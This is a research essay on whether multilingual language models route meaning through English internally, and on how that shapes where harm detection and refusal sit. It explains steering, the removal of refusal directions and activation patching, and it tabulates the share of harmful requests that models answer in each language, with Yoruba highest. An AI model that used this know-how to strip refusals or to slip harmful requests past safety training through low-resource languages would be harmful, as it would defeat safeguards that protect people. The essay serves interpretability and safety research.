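# Does an internal English pivot determine where safety behavior sits in multilingual language models?

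## How researchers read a multilingual model layer by layer

Most widely used large language models can write in dozens of languages, although most of their training text is in a single language. Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, was trained on text that was 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese, according to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024). When researchers look inside such a model while it works in Chinese or French, they often find English words in its middle layers. One explanation is that the model uses an English pivot, meaning that it handles other languages by passing through English or through internal states that resemble it.

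Developers also rely mostly on English examples when they train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals carry over unevenly to other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) that Google's Gemma-2-9B answered 0.4% of harmful requests in English and 56.6% in Yoruba.

If a model converts a Yoruba request into English before doing anything else, English safety training should cover that request, and a missing refusal would suggest that the conversion went wrong. If harm detection or refusal happens outside any English stage, the missing refusal must have another cause. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to find out at what depth in the network each step happens.

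### From text to vectors and back

Before the model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries. Common English words tend to be single tokens, while words in other languages are often split into several. Wendler and colleagues tested the model on simple words, and 55% of the French ones were single tokens, compared with only 13% of the Russian ones.

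The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, 4,096 numbers long in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. Each layer computes a correction and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector as it enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what the layer adds to it. $F_\ell$ has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens (the formula omits these tokens for brevity), and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the vector has the same number of entries at every depth. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

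After the last layer, the model predicts the next token by multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. It generates refusals through the same process.

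### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A vector from layer 20 is exactly as long as a vector from the last layer, so one can apply the unembedding to it early and see what comes out. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and got recognizable guesses at the next word well before the end of the network. This is the logit lens:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

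The lens first rescales the vector with the same layer normalization that the model applies before its real output. The result shows what the model would predict if all the layers after $\ell$ added nothing.

A network could in principle change its coordinates at every layer, which would stop the logit lens from working. nostalgebraist argues that there is little reason for the coordinates to change, because each layer adds a correction to a common vector and training favors small corrections. In the same post, nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows only some of what is going on. The lens misses any part of a vector that lines up with no token's row in $W_U$, because that part does not affect the scores, but later layers may still use it.

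Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 a prompt that lists four French words with their Chinese translations (such as "neige" with "雪", for snow), then gives "fleur" and leaves the Chinese blank. Llama-2 correctly fills in "花". The logit lens, applied to the last token of the prompt, yields no sensible word in the first half of the layers. Then "flower" becomes the top prediction, though the prompt contains no English, and "花" overtakes it only near the final layer.

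A toy example with invented numbers shows what such a reading establishes. Each vector has two coordinates, the first for meaning and the second for language. The vocabulary contains only "flower", with the row (2, 1), and "花", with the row (2, −1). If a middle layer holds the vector (1, 0.5), its dot products with these rows give "flower" a score of 2.5 and "花" a score of 1.5, which softmax turns into 73% and 27%. A later layer adds (0, −1.5), so the vector becomes (1, −1), the scores become 1 and 3, and "花" gets 88%. The lens therefore shows a move from English to Chinese, although the middle vector was mostly meaning and leaned only slightly toward English. A vector of (1, 0), with no lean, would have split the probability evenly.

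The logit lens has a more basic weakness, which is that the unembedding was only ever fitted to the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured how far its average output strays from the model's real output. In the model GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which is large. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top guess in more than half the layers was often just the token that had gone in. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer (together, an affine map) and applies them before the unembedding:

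$$\text{softmax}(W_U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The map is trained to match the model's own final prediction, so it learns to translate a middle layer's coordinates into the last layer's. This gives much better readings on ordinary text.

However, this correction can hide an English pivot. The final prediction for the "fleur" prompt is Chinese, so a tuned lens learns to turn whatever the middle layers hold into Chinese, including any English. Wendler and colleagues kept to the plain logit lens for this reason. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut showed in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) that how much English a researcher finds depends on the method used to look for it.

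### Safety training and its English data

Learning to predict text does not by itself teach a model to refuse requests. Developers add refusal in a later round of training, and one common method uses preferences. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) describes training data in triples: a harmful request, a "chosen" response that refuses it, and a "rejected" response that complies. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. This procedure specifies only which outputs to favor, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether the model has become better at recognizing harm or simply refuses more readily, and in which layers the change happened.

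Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) contained only English. A large part of the reason is that aligning a model separately in each language is expensive and often impractical, so developers have an incentive to train in English and hope that the result generalizes. Datasets that claim to cover many languages can also have little data in some of them. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited such claims and found no native-language examples for self-harm or sexual content in either of the two tiers of African languages they studied.

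A model that refuses harmful requests in a language with little or no safety training must have inherited that behavior from training in other languages. Researchers usually measure how far this inheritance has failed by the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers (some papers call it the attack success rate). This measure is slightly imprecise outside English. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used 572 machine-translated requests per language, translated the responses back into English and had a classifier judge them, so translation errors can affect both the requests and the responses.

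### Harm as a direction

The two lenses read out words. To find something like "this request is harmful" inside a model, researchers usually look for a direction in the residual stream instead. They run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the vector at a chosen layer and token position, average within each set, and subtract:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_\ell(x)$$

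The result is the harm direction for that layer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used 128 prompts in each set.

Suppose two harmful prompts give the two-dimensional vectors (5, 3) and (7, 5), which average (6, 4), and two harmless prompts give (2, 1) and (4, −1), which average (3, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4), and dividing that by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with the vector (4, 2) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 along this direction. The harmful average scores 6.8 and the harmless average 1.8, so the new prompt falls between them, slightly nearer the harmless side.

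Such a direction may separate the two sets of prompts even if the model doesn't use it. For example, it might reflect that the harmful prompts are shorter or all begin with "write". To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers intervene while the model runs. Steering adds the direction, or a multiple of it, to the residual stream, which in the example moves (4, 2) to (7, 6) and raises its score from 4 to 9. If the model then refuses a harmless request, adding the direction is sufficient to produce refusal. The opposite intervention sets the score to zero and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If the model stops refusing, the direction was necessary for refusal. Arditi and colleagues report both effects in 13 open chat models, with one direction per model.

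A steering experiment needs a control because any large enough change to a network's activations can disrupt its behavior. Kompella and Mahajan (2026) included one in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, their study of Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. Steering along the harm direction made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random vector of the same length. Steering along the harm direction also turned only 4% of harmless requests into refusals.

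Researchers also use activation patching and sparse autoencoders. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. For example, one could save the layer-15 state from an English request that the model refuses, insert it into the run on the Yoruba translation, and check whether the model now refuses. If it does, the inserted state carried something that the Yoruba run lacked. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits a residual-stream vector into many features, few of them active at once. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders with 16,384 features on Gemma-2-9B to compare eleven kinds of refusal. At each of three depths, they found about 880 features tied to all eleven kinds, plus others specific to a topic or to a style of declining.

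### Harm and refusal need not share a direction

Arditi and colleagues called their vector a refusal direction because adding or removing it changes refusals, but they computed it from harmful and harmless prompts. A well-behaved chat model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so the difference between the average activations can represent recognition of harm, refusal, or a mixture of both.

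Researchers can separate harmfulness from refusal by reading the model at different tokens. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) took one direction from the last token of the user's instruction and another from the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting marks that precede the model's turn. They then appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, with "No" and "Certainly" as the permitted answers. Steering a harmless request along the earlier direction flipped the answer to "Certainly". Steering along the later one mostly left it at "No", even though that direction produces refusals in normal use. This is good evidence that the earlier direction tracks harm. It is less clear what the later one tracks, because "No" could also be the start of a refusal. When a reader raised this, one of the researchers agreed that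 the later direction may work shallowly, by drawing out refusal words.

Another way to find a direction is to sort examples by whether the model refused or answered. Kompella and Mahajan computed a harm direction from harmful and benign prompts and, independently, a refusal direction from refused and answered outputs. They compared the two by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The absolute value of the cosine never exceeded 0.10 at any layer. The refusal direction also depends on which prompts the model refused. Joad and colleagues computed one direction by contrasting refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, and another by contrasting refused harmless prompts with answered harmless ones. The cosine between these two directions was also about 0.10. Sampling noise does not explain the low value, since directions computed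 from fresh samples of the harmful-prompt contrast had a cosine of 0.96 with a large-sample version.

The relation between the harm and refusal directions can also change with depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the two are most similar around layer 12 and become less similar in layers 20 to 28. A claim that "the safety direction" is the same in two languages is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which contrast produced the direction, at which token and at which layer. Below, a harm direction is one computed from harmful and harmless prompts. A refusal direction is one that raises or lowers refusals when researchers add or remove it, and a single vector can be both.

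### Three things "pivot" can mean

People who say that a model "thinks in English" may have quite different claims in mind.

- **A lexical pivot.** The model represents actual English words and then translates them. For "fleur", it would arrive at the word "flower" and look for the Chinese equivalent.
- **An English-biased concept space.** The model represents the concept of a flower, and that representation happens to lie nearer to "flower" than to "花" or "fleur". This is the vector (1, 0.5) in the toy calculation, and it is how Wendler and colleagues read their own results.
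- **Language-neutral concepts.** The representation encodes the meaning in the same way whatever the language and lies no closer to English than to Chinese, like the vector (1, 0). On this view there is no English pivot.

Researchers cannot distinguish the lexical pivot from the biased concept space with the logit lens alone, because "flower" would rank first in either case. The role of English may also differ by type of word. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut et al., 2025) found further evidence that models make decisions about meaning in English, but found no English bias for non-lexical words, which serve a grammatical function.

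The three claims have different implications for safety. If English is a lexical pivot, English refusal training should reach any request the model can translate internally, so successful translation should predict refusal. If the concept space is biased toward English, that link should be looser, and refusals should weaken as a language's representations get further from the English ones. If concepts are language-neutral, English has no privileged place in the network. English safety training could still spread to other languages through the shared concepts, but the amount of English in the middle layers would do little to predict which languages benefit.

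### Before, during and after the middle band

The most useful landmark for locating safety behavior is the middle band, the stretch of layers where meaning shapes the representations more than language identity does. Kompella and Mahajan located it in Sarvam-30B by training a simple classifier to identify, from the residual stream, which of six languages a prompt was in. Its accuracy was 99.6% at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% by layer 18, the last layer, compared with 17% for random guessing. The dip in accuracy marks the middle band, but 40% is still well above chance, so some trace of the language survives throughout.

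A safety computation *before* the band works on states that differ considerably between languages. What the model learned from English prompts would then transfer poorly to Yoruba, and each language would need its own examples. *Within* the band, one computation can serve every language whose requests are represented well there. A computation *after* the band starts from shared meaning but operates while the model is turning that meaning into the words of a particular language, so English training might strengthen refusals in English and leave those in Yoruba weak. The model could recognize harm and produce a refusal in different places, so it could detect the harm in a Yoruba request and still answer it.

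Layer numbers do not carry over between models, as layer 11 is past the midpoint of Sarvam-30B's 19 layers but early in the 80 layers of the largest Llama-2. They may not even carry over between languages in one model. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compares English with several languages of the former Soviet Union, taking the English refusal direction from layer 30. At that layer, the direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language, is at almost exactly a right angle to the English one, so the two appear to share nothing. Looking across all layers, however, reveals two refusal signals that a comparison at layer 30 alone would have missed. The Bashkir signal is strongest at around layers 35 to 40, and a weaker one for Tajik peaks at around layers 20 to 25.

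## The case that models work through English

Translating a prompt into English first often improves a language model's answer. Wendler and colleagues tested whether models trained mostly on English do something like this internally. Many people assumed that they do, but the team knew of no earlier attempt to measure it.

### Single words in Llama-2

The logit lens returns tokens, and many tokens belong to more than one language ("an" is a word in English, French and German). Wendler and colleagues therefore needed prompts where the next token was obvious and clearly belonged to one language. They chose 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They translated these into German, French and Russian, and dropped any word that begins with the same token as its English equivalent, such as the French "photographier".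 This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

They used the words in three tasks. The translation task is the one with "fleur" and "花" described above. In the repetition task, the prompt shows four words written twice each, and the model has to copy a fifth. In the cloze task, the model fills a blank in a sentence, such as one about an object that people use to play soccer and basketball. At every layer, the researchers recorded the probability the lens gave to the correct word in the target language and to its English equivalent.

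The three sizes of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, behaved alike. On translation and cloze prompts with Chinese answers, the average readings resembled those in the "fleur" example, with English leading from around the middle of the network until Chinese rose sharply over the last five layers. Mistral-7B, from a different developer, showed the same pattern.

The repetition task is a useful check because copying a word shouldn't require knowing what it means. The probability of the English word still rose first in German, French and Russian, though less strongly than in the other tasks. In Chinese, the probabilities of the English and Chinese words rose together. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains the difference. They chose Chinese words that were single tokens, but only 43% of the German words were, and even fewer of the Russian ones. The detour through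 English seems to be smaller when a word has its own token in the language. If the tokenizer splits a word, the word has no row of its own in the unembedding, so the lens can detect only its first piece. Some of the English signal may therefore come from the tokenizer's vocabulary rather than from how the model represents meaning.

The languages in which models refuse least reliably also tend to have few tokens of their own. Of the languages Wendler and colleagues tested, Estonian was the closest to this, with only one of 99 words being a single token. The smallest Llama-2 model translated into Estonian less reliably than into the other languages, but the logit lens again showed English first and Estonian only in the last layers.

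### Token energy

In the largest model, Wendler and colleagues divided the translation task into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens reading | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how undecided the reading is. It would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, while 1 to 2 bits corresponds to a choice among two to four equally likely tokens. Token energy measures how much of a vector points toward tokens at all, and so how much of it the lens can pick up:

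$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

Here $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding for token $t$, and $v$ is the number of tokens. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the vector and the rows, and the denominator is the same average among the rows themselves. A vector that overlaps with the tokens as much as a typical token does has an energy of 100%.

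In the earlier toy vocabulary, "flower" is at (2, 1) and "花" is at (2, −1). The vector (1, 0.5) points in the same direction as "flower", and its energy is 100%. If we add a third coordinate, which is zero for both tokens, and change the vector to (1, 0.5, 5), the scores are still 2.5 and 1.5 (ignoring the rescaling step before the lens), so "flower" still leads by 73% to 27%. But the energy falls to 22%, because most of the vector now lies along the third coordinate, where both tokens are zero.

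Layers 41 to 70 of Llama-2 look like this longer vector. The energy stayed around 20% while English led and rose only when Chinese overtook it. If the model turned "fleur" into the English word and then translated that word into Chinese, one might expect the middle layers to hold something close to the row for "flower", with high energy. Wendler and colleagues therefore favor an English-biased concept space, in which the middle layers also carry information about the context and the target language. They still call English a pivot, but a semantic one rather than a purely lexical one.

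This is a reasonable reading, but token energy doesn't rule out a lexical pivot. Even in the last layers, where the model selects a particular Chinese word, the energy reaches only 30%, so a vector can evidently encode a specific word and still have low energy. The middle layers could therefore hold the English word "flower" together with a lot of other information.

### Running text in four languages

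Word lists are a narrow test, since ordinary text has grammar and usually allows several next words. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Lisa Schut, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar had four models continue open-ended prompts in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Each model wrote 720 sentences. GPT-4o compared each word with the English words that the logit lens had found in the model's internal states and rated the closest match from 1 to 5. Words rated 4 (a close synonym) or higher counted as routed through English. This criterion is generous, since one worked example in GPT-4o's instructions gives the Dutch "waarop" ("on which") a 4 because the list contains "how".

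The shares of words routed through English were as follows, with the number of main training languages that the paper lists for each model:

| Model | Training languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
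| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

Nouns and verbs often passed through English. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote the French words, but it showed no English for "du" or "le". In Llama and Aya, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely passed through English. An English-based safety mechanism could still work, because what makes a request harmful is mostly in its nouns and verbs. Some of the apparent routing through English is ambiguous because words such as "water" are spelled the same in Dutch and English.

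Models trained on more languages route less through English, as expected if the English form comes from the training data. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, studied a smaller Aya-23 model and found that it draws on related languages when translating rather than a single pivot. Bayazit and colleagues also found weaker English signals in more multilingual models. But the number of languages doesn't fully explain the differences between models. French and German are well represented in the training of both Mixtral and Llama, yet Mixtral routes both languages through English more than Llama does. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may route more because they have less room for separate representations. Aya doesn't fit this explanation well, since it has half as many parameters as Llama but routes less.

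### Interventions on the English form

Schut and colleagues tested whether the models use the English form by steering them. They added one vector for a topic, computed from sentences about it (such as "love" minus "hate"), and another that pushed the model toward the intended language. They counted steering as successful if the target word appeared and the text didn't become repetitive.

Topic vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language should work about equally well if the concept space were universal, so the result favors a space centered on English. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu et al., 2024) similarly reports that intervening through a model's dominant language, usually English, changes its behavior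 in predictable ways.

This is the strongest evidence in the study because it concerns the model's behavior and not only the lens readings. But there is another possible explanation. A model trained mostly on English probably separates "love" from "hate" more cleanly in English, so the English vector would contain less noise and could steer better even if all languages shared one neutral concept space. The vectors for a given topic had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 across languages, so most of what they encode is shared.

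Qian and Scherrer (2026) provide more recent causal evidence in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They took texts that Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, translated well in one direction and badly in another, then patched the last token's state from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. When the good run was translating into English, patching at around layers 15 to 17 began to switch the output to English. A state from an unrelated sentence caused the same switch, so at that depth the patch supplied a choice of language but no content. Content began to transfer only at layer 17. In a reading-comprehension test, patching in the state from a correctly answered version of the question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while a state from a different question left accuracy near chance. The model settled on a specific language other than English only at about layer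 24. They found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

These experiments make it hard to dismiss English as a display effect, at least in these models. But they also suggest that, if the choice of English is separate from the content, English may be a provisional setting for the output rather than the form in which the model holds meaning. In the toy example, adding a default lean toward English (0, 0.5) to a neutral concept (1, 0) gives (1, 0.5), and the lens still shows "flower".

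### From English concepts to English safety

Wendler and colleagues had Llama-2 complete word lists, and Schut and colleagues later had models write sentences about things like animals, buses and supermarkets. Neither study measured refusal. Qian and Scherrer chose a model without instruction training so that alignment wouldn't affect their results.

Schut and colleagues' most safety-relevant result is a count of explicit words in the models' internal states. In Llama-3.1-70B, the frequency was 18.35% for Dutch, compared with 6.25% for English and 8.13% for German. They note that Llama's developers had tuned it for safety in English, French and German but not in Dutch, and suggest that models may need safety tuning for individual languages. Their figures don't fit this explanation well, because Mandarin isn't among the languages they list for Llama either, yet its frequency was 7.19%, lower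 than the 11.25% for French. The frequency of explicit words in a middle layer is also weak evidence of whether the model would refuse a harmful request.

Other researchers have connected the English pivot to safety. Wang and colleagues cite the evidence for it as a reason to expect refusal to generalize across languages, either because what the model learned in English transfers or because refusal is universal. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) say that models often process safety through an internal English translation. They describe failures in African languages as cases where a harmful prompt falls outside the boundary the model learned in English.

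One can spell out the hypothesis behind these remarks as three premises:

1. The middle layers hold the content of a request in an English-like form, whatever language the request is in.
2. Safety training attaches to that form, so the model learns to recognize harm and start a refusal from it.
3. A language inherits refusals to the extent that its content reaches that form.

This hypothesis is attractive because one mechanism would explain why safety behavior carries over to some languages and fails in others. Gemma-2-9B answered more than half of Wang and colleagues' harmful requests in Yoruba but only 1.4% in German. On this view, Yoruba content often fails to reach the English-like form that German content reaches. The hypothesis also fits Kompella and Mahajan's observation that English words such as "harmful" appeared in Sarvam-30B by layer 9 while it was responding in Indian languages.

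A simple formula shows how the premises fit together. Let $h_{\text{EN}}$ be the middle-layer state for a harmful request in English, and $h_L$ the state for the same request in language $L$. Let $r$ be the direction that safety training uses to recognize harm:

$$h_L = a_L h_{\text{EN}} + u_L \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \cdot h_L = a_L (r \cdot h_{\text{EN}}) + r \cdot u_L$$

The number $a_L$ is how much of the English state the other language reproduces, and $u_L$ is the remainder. The first premise implies that $a_L$ is large for languages the model handles well. The second implies that $r \cdot u_L$ is close to zero, because safety training does not act on the remainder. The third then follows, since the harm score depends only on $a_L$. Suppose the English request scores 10 and the model refuses anything above 6. The model then refuses the request in a language with $a_L = 0.8$, where it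 scores 8, but answers it in one with $a_L = 0.5$, where it scores 5.

### What the premises predict

Most of the evidence so far concerns how models produce words, but the first premise concerns how they represent requests. Wendler and colleagues, for example, read the state from which Llama-2 was about to predict its answer. To matter for safety, the English-like form has to be present while the model processes the request, at the request's tokens or just after them. It should appear in the middle layers, no later than the layer where the request's harmfulness becomes readable. If the premise holds, swapping the middle-layer state of a German request for that of its English translation should leave the substance of the answer unchanged. German and Thai states should also each lie closer to English than to each other. If other languages resemble one another more than they resemble English,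 the shared space isn't English-like, even if the lens shows English words.

If safety training attaches to the English-like form, the harm signal should be strongest in the layers where that form is present. A strong signal in the early layers, where states still differ a lot between languages, would count against the premise. Steering is a sharper test. If the premise holds, a harm direction computed from English prompts should produce refusals in Thai at least as well as one computed from Thai prompts, as happened with the topic vectors. If directions from all languages work equally well, the model more likely relies on language-neutral concepts. If each direction works only in its own language, safety would be specific to each language. The premise also implies that safety training in Thai should strengthen refusals in English, because the Thai examples would act on the same form.

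The most practical prediction from the third premise is that researchers could estimate how often a model refuses in a given language from its internal states, before testing any harmful requests. Within one model, compliance should be lower in languages whose states are closer to English. Among models with similar safety training, those that route more through English should refuse more evenly across languages, so Gemma-2-27B should be more even than Aya-23-35B. Copying the English middle-layer state into a Yoruba run should restore the refusal. If the Yoruba state already matches the English one and the model still answers, the failure occurs after the middle layers, and reaching an English-like state isn't enough to produce a refusal.

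A correlation between closeness to English and refusal wouldn't show that an English pivot determines safety behavior, because languages with more training data are likely to score higher on both. The comparison has to hold general ability in the language constant, for instance by comparing two languages in which the model answers harmless questions equally well. The most informative cases are harmful requests that the model answers competently. To give a useful answer in Yoruba, the model must have represented what the request means. If that representation is English-like, the request should have triggered the same refusal as it does in English.

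## The case that harm and refusal are shared across languages

If a model's concepts are language-neutral, safety training can tie refusal to those concepts, so a harmful request in Thai can trigger a refusal without passing through English. Evidence for this view comes from experiments that separate a word's meaning from its language, and from experiments that take a refusal direction from one language and apply it in another.

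### Copying a word between two translations

The logit lens shows which words a state resembles, but not how the model uses that state. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to find out. They ran the smallest Llama-2 on two word-list prompts like the "fleur" one. The task in the source prompt is to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the task in the target prompt is to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's state from the source run into the target run at one layer and let the target run continue. They repeated this at each layer, with 200 pairs of prompts.

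The two prompts differ in both concept and output language, so the answer shows what the copied state contained:

| Layer of the copy | Usual answer | What the copied state supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | neither language nor concept |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | the output language |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian | the output language and the concept |

The output language therefore reaches the last token a few layers before the concept does. Qian and Scherrer later found a similar separation in Gemma-3-4B, where a patch at an earlier layer could switch the output to English without carrying over any content.

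This order is compatible with two accounts. The model might represent the concept independently of language and the output language separately. Or it might carry the German word forward and translate it with a step specific to German and Italian, with another such step for every other pair of languages.

### Averaging a concept over five languages

To distinguish these accounts, Dumas and colleagues first moved the patch to an earlier token. They took the state at the end of the German word for "book" and inserted it at the end of the French word for "lemon", at a chosen layer and all later ones. The model answered with the Chinese word for "book" as long as the patch began by about layer 15. Later patches came too late because the concept had already passed from the word to the last token. Both accounts predict this result.

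They then replaced the single copied state with an average over five source prompts for the same concept. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{L_i}$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{L_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{L_i}$$

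Averaging preserves the concept part and blends only the language parts. If the model instead needs a particular German or Russian word to translate from, the average should be a confusing mixture that lowers the probability of the right answer.

The probability rose. The average also worked better than a single state in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B. As a control, the team averaged states from five prompts that used the same pair of languages but different example words, which did not help. They suggest that averaging across languages works like a majority vote, where the model may represent a concept poorly in one language and the other four correct it.

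The averaged state also worked outside translation. When the team inserted it into a prompt for dictionary definitions, the model's definitions were about as close to the reference definitions as those it wrote when given the word itself, or slightly closer.

The control is the best evidence here against a lexical pivot. If the model had already converted the word in all five languages into English "book", prompts in five languages should supply no more information than five German prompts. The gain in Aya-23-8B is also evidence against a lexical pivot, since Trinley and colleagues found no single pivot language in an Aya-23 model. But a lexical pivot could still explain these results if the conversion into English sometimes fails and the languages where it succeeds outweigh those where it fails.

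Meanings that English combines in one word would provide a sharper test. German has separate words for the edge of a river ("Ufer") and the place where people keep money ("Bank"), while English uses "bank" for both. A model that held only the English word would sometimes translate "Ufer" into French as "banque". The study doesn't test this, because it takes its concepts from a list of 200 basic English words for things one can picture. The researchers also note that they didn't try words like "Waldeinsamkeit", the German term for the feeling of being alone in the woods.

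Averaging does even less to rule out an English-biased concept space. It cancels differences between languages, but not a bias they all share. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the earlier toy vectors to distinguish the input languages, so that "flower" is (1, 0.5, 0.6) when it comes from German and (1, 0.5, −0.6) when it comes from Russian. The average is (1, 0.5, 0), which is as biased toward English as before.

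### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Gender is a useful case for comparing languages because English marks it in only a few words, such as "he" and "she". A model that turned everything into English words would lose most of the gender information in a French or Hebrew sentence. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for gender, number, tense and other grammatical concepts at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B.

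They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and a separate classifier for each concept in each language, using text in 23 languages. For each classifier, they picked the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced its answers. Languages shared up to 50% of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender.

When the team removed the features that at least two languages shared, the classifiers' accuracy in Llama-3-8B fell to 61% on average, which is near chance. It fell to 64% when they removed only the most widely shared quarter of those features. In a translation test, changing one feature was often enough to turn a singular into a plural or a present tense into a past, usually without affecting other grammatical concepts. For some concepts, though, one feature often wasn't enough.

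The overlap was about as large in Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, as in Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. A model evidently doesn't need balanced training data to form shared abstractions. However, the autoencoders were also trained mostly on English text, which favors features that are active in English. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders reconstruct other languages well, but they still expect the shared concepts to be biased toward how they are used in English.

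They also suggest that shared concepts help explain why training a model to avoid toxic output in one language makes it less toxic in others. This is plausible, but a shared feature for the past tense doesn't show that a model's representation of harm is also shared across languages.

### Refusal in fourteen languages

In work presented at NeurIPS 2025, Wang and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction from English works in other languages. They also tested the stronger claim that directions from any language the model handles well are roughly interchangeable.

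Their dataset, PolyRefuse, contains harmful English requests from three existing collections and harmless ones from a fourth, along with Google Translate versions of both in 13 other languages. To check the translations, the team translated the harmful test requests back into English and measured how closely their meaning matched the originals. Most languages scored above 80 out of 100, with Dutch highest at 91 and Yoruba lowest at 72. Some Yoruba requests may therefore have lost part of their meaning in translation.

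The shares of the 572 harmful test requests that each chat model answered were as follows:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
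| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

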